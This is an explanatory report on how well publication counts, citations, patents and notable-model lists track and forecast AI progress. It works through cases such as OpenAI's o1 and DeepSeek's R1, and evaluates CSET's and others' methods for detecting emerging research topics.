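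Suppose a laboratory writes 200 papers a year. Ten are important and would receive 1,000 citations each if published, while the other 190 would receive 20 each. The laboratory then withholds eight of the important papers.

| | Publishes everything | Withholds eight important papers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 200 | 192 | −4% |
| Citations | 13,800 | 5,800 | −58% |
| Important papers | 10 | 2 | −80% |

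The total count hardly changes, but the citation count falls by 58%. Citation-weighted counts usually reflect important work better, so secrecy also distorts them more. A forecaster who took the fall as a sign of slower research would be wrong, because the laboratory made the same discoveries in both cases.

An embargo lowers the publication count only temporarily, unlike withholding papers altogether. If a laboratory normally publishes 100 strategic papers a year and starts delaying them all by six months, it will publish 50 in the first year and 100 in every year after that, though each paper will still come out six months late.

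One laboratory's publication policy can noticeably affect a list of top papers. DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, behind only Meta and the rest of Google, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha, reported by Sifted.

Secrecy may also slow research. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of an AI startup argues that DeepMind's rules will stifle innovation. If he is right, a fall in published papers could reflect both unpublished progress and a real slowdown, since researchers can't build on each other's work.

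### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. By its own figures, o1 solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI said it trained o1 with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, and that o1 improved with more training and with more time to work on an answer. OpenAI didn't publish a paper explaining how to reproduce the training. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

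The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, on 20 January 2025, with a paper describing its methods. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers. Each correct attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 and each wrong one earns 0. DeepSeek's algorithm then scores attempt *i* against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

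If one attempt out of four is correct, it scores about 1.73 and each of the others scores −0.58. Training makes the steps in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With this kind of training, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the AIME problems to 71%.

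OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had already described the algorithm it used in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1.

The table shows when different indicators would register the advance, assuming the AI Index keeps its current schedule. The patent dates also assume that OpenAI applied for a patent on the day it announced o1, although it may have kept the method secret instead.

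| Indicator | When | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | September 2024 | A large improvement by OpenAI |
| Count of preprints | January 2025 | One more paper, from DeepSeek |
| Published patent applications | March 2026 | One application from OpenAI |
| AI Index total of papers | 2027 edition | One more paper for 2025 |
| AI Index top 100 | 2027 edition | Probably one paper, credited to China |
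| AI Index total of patents | 2029 edition | One patent, if the grant takes as long as the transformer's |

OpenAI posted a preprint about o1 in December 2024, but it mainly covers safety tests. In a tally of preprints, it would count the same as a paper that explains a new method.

Researchers who want to build on the method will mostly cite DeepSeek's paper, because it describes something they can use. A forecaster relying on citations would therefore conclude that a Chinese company made the breakthrough in 2025, even though an American company had a working system in 2024.

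However, the method was secret for only about four months, which makes little difference to annual counts that already arrive years late. As long as at least one capable laboratory rediscovers such methods and publishes them, papers will eventually record most breakthroughs. But if DeepSeek had also kept its method secret, the delay could have been much longer.

### Signs of more openness

Some laboratories do share part of their work. DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, which exposed its methods to outside criticism. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights (the trained parameters) of two reasoning models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Open weights let outsiders test and adapt a model, but don't reveal how the company trained it.

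The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, also publishes its data and training code. Its OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. So published research can still include important progress, though similar scores on several benchmarks don't show the two models are equally capable in general.

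### Counting notable models instead

Epoch AI's list of notable models avoids some of these problems because a model can qualify without a methods paper. It needs to meet only one of several criteria, such as advancing the state of the art, having historical importance, being widely used or being highly cited. Epoch AI's documentation sets the thresholds at one million monthly users for wide use and 1,000 citations for being highly cited.

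Citations therefore still affect the list, but they help older models more than new ones. A 2025 university model that didn't beat the best systems may take years to reach 1,000 citations, while a company's chatbot can qualify within weeks. Industry's 92% share of the 2025 models may fall as more university models reach the threshold.

The list can also change substantially after publication. The PDF of the AI Index chapter, which uses data as of February 2026, reports 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025. The web version of Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports 59 and 35. It doesn't explain the difference, but Epoch AI regularly adds models to past years. If the difference reflects 14 added models, the 2025 total rises from 95 to 109. The count would then have increased from 98 in 2024 instead of falling slightly, unless the 2024 total has also risen.

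Counting notable models has the same weakness as counting papers, because a major advance and a modest update each count as one. A company that releases frequent updates can therefore appear to be making more progress than one that releases a single, much better model. OpenAI alone had 19 models on the 2025 list.

Epoch AI's staff also have to decide which models deserve a place on the list, and they can only consider models they know about. A model that a company uses only internally and never mentions in public won't be on the list, and staff may overlook models with little documentation in English. Even the national figures depend on publications, since Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country based on where its paper's authors work.

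### What to watch inside companies

Internal models matter most if companies use them to speed up AI research. In July 2025, CSET held a workshop on this possibility with people from leading AI companies, government, universities and other organisations. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes seven signs of automation to watch for inside companies, and marks those that seem especially valuable or easy to collect.

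| Sign | What it could reveal | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| How companies divide research spending | Whether they trust AI agents with more of their computing power | |
| Whom they hire and lay off | Whether they expect AI to replace junior engineers | |
| Size and difficulty of tasks given to AI | How much of the research AI does, and how often people step in | Valuable |
| Which tasks people do | Whether researchers keep finding new work that AI can't do | |
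| Gap between internal and public models | How far ahead the private systems are | Easy to collect |
| Speed of research progress | Whether automation is producing better methods faster | Valuable, easy to collect |
| Researchers' impressions | Which parts of the work still need people | Valuable, easy to collect |

One way to measure the speed of research progress is to track how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance in training. A method that halves this amount has the same effect as doubling a company's computing power. A company that used to find such an improvement every year and now finds one every six months has doubled its pace. That pace is much closer to what a forecaster wants to know than the number of papers the company publishes.

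These signs have drawbacks too. They show automation that has already happened, and companies may not want to share them because they reveal how the business works. Toner and colleagues say that the information companies do share is patchy, and warn that companies may choose evidence that appeals to investors. New transparency rules in California and the European Union do little to make companies disclose this kind of information.

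Even complete data might not settle how fast AI will improve. Workshop participants who expected rapid progress could explain an AI system's weakness as a temporary software problem, while those who expected slower progress could explain a success by saying AI had automated only the easy tasks.

Public papers would probably show very little of such a change. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with engineering, such as writing code, which companies rarely describe in papers. One participant from a leading company had used internal AI tools to create about 1,000 training environments, far more than he could have made himself. That work could improve the company's next model without leading to any publications.

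Toner and colleagues also expect that more automated research would leave less written output that people can follow. They think research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until companies start using the resulting systems externally. If a company doubled its pace of research but kept the additional results to itself, it would publish as many papers as before. If it let AI systems write up routine results, the number of papers could rise sharply while the important discoveries stayed private.

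## Have publication data given early warning of AI advances?

Several groups have used publication data to forecast where AI research was heading, and some of their forecasts can now be checked. Nearly all the forecasts were about what researchers would write about. Forecasting transformative AI requires predicting what AI systems will be able to do, so these forecasts help only if the papers come before the capability.

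### Forecasts of papers and of benchmark scores

One project asked people to forecast both. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament with cash prizes on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of thousands of forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) compared those answers with the site's combined forecasts.

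The publication questions were all about how many papers on a given branch of machine learning would appear on arXiv before a given date. Other questions were about the best scores on benchmarks, the computing power that a dollar buys, or the market value of technology companies.

Each forecast gave probabilities for a range of possible answers, so Prieto could check where in that range the true answer fell. If forecasters had given an 80% chance to numbers below the true answer, it was at the 80th percentile. Without bias, the true answers' percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. For all the questions combined, they were, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

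| Subject of the questions | Error in the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low |
| Number of papers | Too high |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Economic measures | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |

In Prieto's main test, the difference between benchmarks and each of the other subjects was statistically significant, though the evidence was weakest for economic measures. The overestimates were often large. When a forecast was too high, the answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, whereas a well-calibrated forecaster would expect four times as many answers between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. The least accurate forecasts were of computing power, economic measures and benchmarks, so the forecasts of papers were biased but not the least accurate.

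The forecasters did know something about the subject, as about 70% of their combined forecasts did better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. Metaculus found that forecasts also beat an even spread on a larger set of 88 numerical questions about AI, with an average error score of 0.096 compared with 0.172.

In this tournament, fewer papers appeared than expected, but benchmark results were better than forecast. A forecaster who lowered her benchmark forecasts because of the shortfall in papers would have made them less accurate.

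Papers and capability could still be related despite this result, because the questions about them didn't cover matching subjects and dates. Prieto also doubts that the arXiv questions measured much. Some covered only about six months, and over such a short time conference dates may matter more than the growth of the field. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) reported in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* that the number of AI papers posted to arXiv each month was doubling about every 23 months. That is only 20% growth in six months, which a change in one big conference's deadline could easily hide.

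### When is a topic taking off?

A forecaster could instead look for individual topics that are about to grow. Ghaemmaghami, Schiffauerova and Ebadi (2022) point out in *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* that emerging topics have no agreed definition. Their method combines papers with patents, but they used it to identify topics that had emerged during the period they studied, which is easier than forecasting.

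CSET uses citations to define topics. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) started with about 55 million articles and the 1.4 billion citation links between them. An algorithm searched for clusters of articles that cite each other much more often than they would by chance. Rahkovsky and colleagues removed clusters with fewer than 50 articles, then added each leftover article to the remaining cluster it shared the most citation links with. This produced 126,915 clusters across all fields of science. Unlike a keyword search, this method can find a new topic before researchers have agreed on a name for it.

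CSET then measures each cluster's share of all the papers published in a year. Its yearly growth is

$$g = \left(\frac{S_T}{S_P}\right)^{1/(T-P)} - 1$$

where *T* is the target year, three years after the forecast, and *P* is the year in which the cluster's share was highest up to the time of the forecast. *S<sub>T</sub>* and *S<sub>P</sub>* are its shares in those years. Growth above 8% a year counts as extreme. A cluster at its peak when CSET makes the forecast therefore has to increase its share by 26% in three years. If it peaked two years earlier, it has to end up 47% above that peak, so a cluster that is merely recovering from a bad year doesn't qualify.

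According to CSET, the 8% threshold is based on a method for analysing business portfolios that uses 10% revenue growth, so it has nothing to do with AI.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, defined topics by keywords. They collected 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, used software to extract key phrases, and merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model". They say a topic "explodes" if it has at least three times as many papers in its best year between 2023 and 2025 as in 2022.

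Khanbayov and Kurban's definition depends on the field's overall growth, though they think using a ratio prevents this. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic with 100 papers in 2022 would have had about 227 in 2025 just by keeping its share. To reach 300, it had to increase that share by 32%, not much more than CSET requires.

### The warning signs

CSET's original forecasts used a model from Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*. They tried ten possible warning signs and kept four:

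$$\text{score} = 0.292\,s + 0.473\,v + 0.100\,r + 0.113\,j$$

Here *s* is higher the more recently the cluster's share peaked, and *v* is higher the newer its papers are. The third term, *r*, shows whether the papers have begun to cite more recent work than they used to, and *j* is based on how many of them appeared in the 250 top journals. All four are on a common scale, so the weights show that the age of the papers matters most. Once the model included these four terms, the size of a cluster added almost nothing to its predictions.

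The timing of a cluster's peak is alone a strong predictor of extreme growth. Among clusters with at least 20 papers in 2013, 18% of those then at their peak went on to extreme growth, compared with 0.03% of those that had peaked more than five years earlier.

Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning signature is simpler. They flag a topic if it meets all of these conditions:

- It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
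- It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the past two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

Both methods mostly pick topics that are new and already growing, so they can't warn of an advance that nobody has begun to write about. Extrapolation also tends to work worst for the newest topics. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) used arXiv data to compare ways of forecasting technologies, including the traditional S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. It reports that this curve was about as accurate as a standard statistical method, except for a small minority of emerging technologies, where the curve's errors were larger. A neural network reduced the average error by 14%.

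### How often the warnings were right

Klavans and colleagues scored their model with a measure from weather forecasting, the critical success index:

$$\text{CSI} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

The target score was 25%, a figure from a research programme for the American intelligence agencies. If 100 clusters grow rapidly, a forecaster who correctly predicts 50 of them, misses the other 50 and raises 100 false alarms scores 50/200, or exactly 25%.

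In tests on past data that left out clusters with fewer than 20 papers, the model passed in most years. It also passed in ten of the eleven computing disciplines. With the small clusters included, it failed in every year. A much simpler rule, flagging every larger cluster that is at its peak, would have had 967 hits, 4,430 false alarms and 210 misses in 2013. That gives it a score of only 17%, so the model's other warning signs do help.

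Many of these tests were easier than real forecasting. When Klavans and colleagues clustered papers from past years, they relied partly on citations from later papers, which forecasters in those years would not have had.

CSET's later results were worse. ETO, which runs the tool, reports in *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* that only about 10% of flagged clusters went on to extreme growth. Since up to 9% of all clusters grow that fast, users may have learned very little from a warning.

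Rahkovsky and colleagues had used this approach to forecast extreme growth for 161 of 600 large AI clusters between May 2020 and May 2023. If 10% of the warnings were right, about 16 of those clusters grew as forecast. The true number may be higher, because the 10% figure covers all of science and AI was booming.

ETO has since replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 inputs. It was much more accurate on the 20% of clusters that ETO held back for testing, but those clusters came from the same years as the training data. If a boom in language models lifted clusters in both groups, the network could do well on the test without being able to forecast the next boom. Its current forecasts, for 2026 to 2028, include clusters on vision-language models for controlling robots and on AI agents in space exploration.

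Khanbayov and Kurban tested their warning signs on 223 topics that had at least ten papers in 2022:

| | Tripled by 2025 | Did not triple |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

Of the flagged topics, 27% tripled, twice the rate for all 223 topics (13.5%), and 63% of the topics that tripled had been flagged. The critical success index is 23%, just below the target that Klavans and colleagues used.

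The false alarms include causal inference and federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on separate devices. Both reached 2.5 times their 2022 level, so they outgrew the field but narrowly missed the threshold. Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a system on recorded experience, was a clearer false alarm, reaching 1.6 times its 2022 level.

The misses included generative models and interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally). Both more than quadrupled, but they were too old to meet the first condition. Excluding old ideas is a serious weakness, because they can take off many years later, as LSTM did.

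The true number of misses is probably higher, because the test excluded topics with too few papers in 2022. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents before answering, grew from one paper in 2023 to 97 in 2025, but it would have had too few papers in 2022 to be included.

The test wasn't entirely blind either. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but they chose the four conditions after looking at five famous examples. These included large language models and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of representing scenes), which both took off after 2021.

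The same conditions, applied to 2025 data, flag 126 topics as likely to grow between 2026 and 2028. If the earlier hit rate holds, about 34 of them will triple. The table shows some of the strongest candidates.

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 27 | 100 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 |
| Language models that also handle images or sound | 12 | 67 |
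| AI agents | 12 | 51 |
| World models | 10 | 40 |

World models predict how an environment will change in response to an action, and mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the exact procedures inside a neural network. Khanbayov and Kurban's boldest forecast is that reasoning will reach 500 or more papers a year by 2026 or 2027. That could come true without the topic exploding by their own definition, because 500 papers would be only 2.3 times the 2025 figure and an explosion would require 648.

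### Predicting which ideas researchers will combine

A new line of research often starts when someone combines two existing ideas. Krenn and colleagues tried to predict such combinations with a benchmark called Science4Cast. They extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers posted to arXiv between 1992 and 2020. They linked any two concepts that appeared together in a title or abstract, which gave almost 18 million links.

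The task is to rank 10 million pairs of unlinked concepts by how likely researchers are to combine them within one, three or five years. In a 2021 competition version, described in *A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022), entrants saw the network as of 2017 and had to predict its 2020 links.

The best methods gave a machine learning model features that people had designed, such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbours two concepts shared. One leading entry fed such features to a combination of decision trees and a neural network for graphs. Methods that had to discover useful features for themselves, including one based on a transformer, did worse. A formula with no machine learning at all was competitive:

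$$s_{ij} = k_i + k_j$$

where *k<sub>i</sub>* and *k<sub>j</sub>* are the numbers of links that the two concepts already have. A pair with 20 and 15 links scores 35 and ranks above a pair with 10 and 5. In other words, researchers tend to combine concepts that are already popular.

The top methods ranked real links above other pairs 93% of the time (an AUC of 0.93). For pairs that appeared together in at least three later papers, the figure was over 0.99.

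A forecaster using a method with an AUC of 0.93 would still get many false alarms, because researchers combined only 1% to 3% of the pairs. Suppose researchers combine 2% of the 10 million pairs, and the method flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. These rates are invented but typical of an AUC of about 0.93. The method would flag 160,000 pairs correctly and 980,000 wrongly, so only 14% of its warnings would be right.

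Krenn and colleagues acknowledge that predicting a link does not show how important it is. They also note that the most predictable combinations may not be surprising, while high-impact research often comes from unexpected ones. A method could therefore get better at Science4Cast by learning what ordinary research looks like and still miss the next foundational breakthrough. Some links are hardly ideas, since the most connected concepts in the network include "real world" and "experimental result".

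### Did the papers come before the systems?

None of the forecasts of topics or links was checked against AI capabilities. Khanbayov and Kurban's counts of papers at five conferences can at least be compared with the dates of well-known AI systems.

| Topic | Early system | Papers in that year | Papers in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | GPT-3 (2020) | Fewer than 340 | 3,720 |
| Diffusion models | Stable Diffusion (2022) | About 128 | About 2,101 |
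| Reasoning | o1 (2024) | 47 | 216 |

In each case, most of the papers came after a system had shown what the method could do. The number of papers on language models stayed below 340 a year until 2022, then rose to 944 in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. The pattern is even clearer for reasoning, a keyword that didn't appear in the 2023 data. The 2024 data weren't complete until the NeurIPS conference that December, three months after OpenAI announced o1.

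The older data from Krenn and colleagues fit this pattern. "Neural network" became the most connected concept in their network again in 2015, three years after AlexNet. Part of that delay arises because the measure adds up links from all earlier years and so changes slowly.

Diffusion models are the best case for early warning. The paper that set off the surge appeared in 2020, two years before Stable Diffusion. But the five conferences had almost no papers on the topic before 2021, so a method that requires several papers at several conferences would have given a warning only after most of those two years had passed.

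A surge in papers could still be a sign of further progress. Thousands of researchers working on AI agents may well make them better, even if the first useful agents came before most of the papers. To test this, someone could check whether, after Khanbayov and Kurban's method flagged 71 topics in 2022, AI systems improved faster on benchmarks related to those topics than on benchmarks for the other 152 topics. That would be hard to do for topics such as causal inference, which have no obvious benchmark.

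For now, publication data seem more useful for deciding what to ask experts about than for making forecasts directly. An expert who reviewed only the 71 flagged topics would have covered about a third of the list and seen nearly two-thirds of the topics that tripled. CSET's *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* reports that past technology forecasts generally did better when they combined quantitative analysis with human judgement.

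Gruetzemacher (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a doctoral dissertation and the study closest to this question. He tried bibliometric analysis, the statistical study of publications, alongside a survey, interviews, the Delphi technique and new ways of mapping possible futures. He argued that forecasting transformative AI requires combining such statistics with expert judgement and scenarios.
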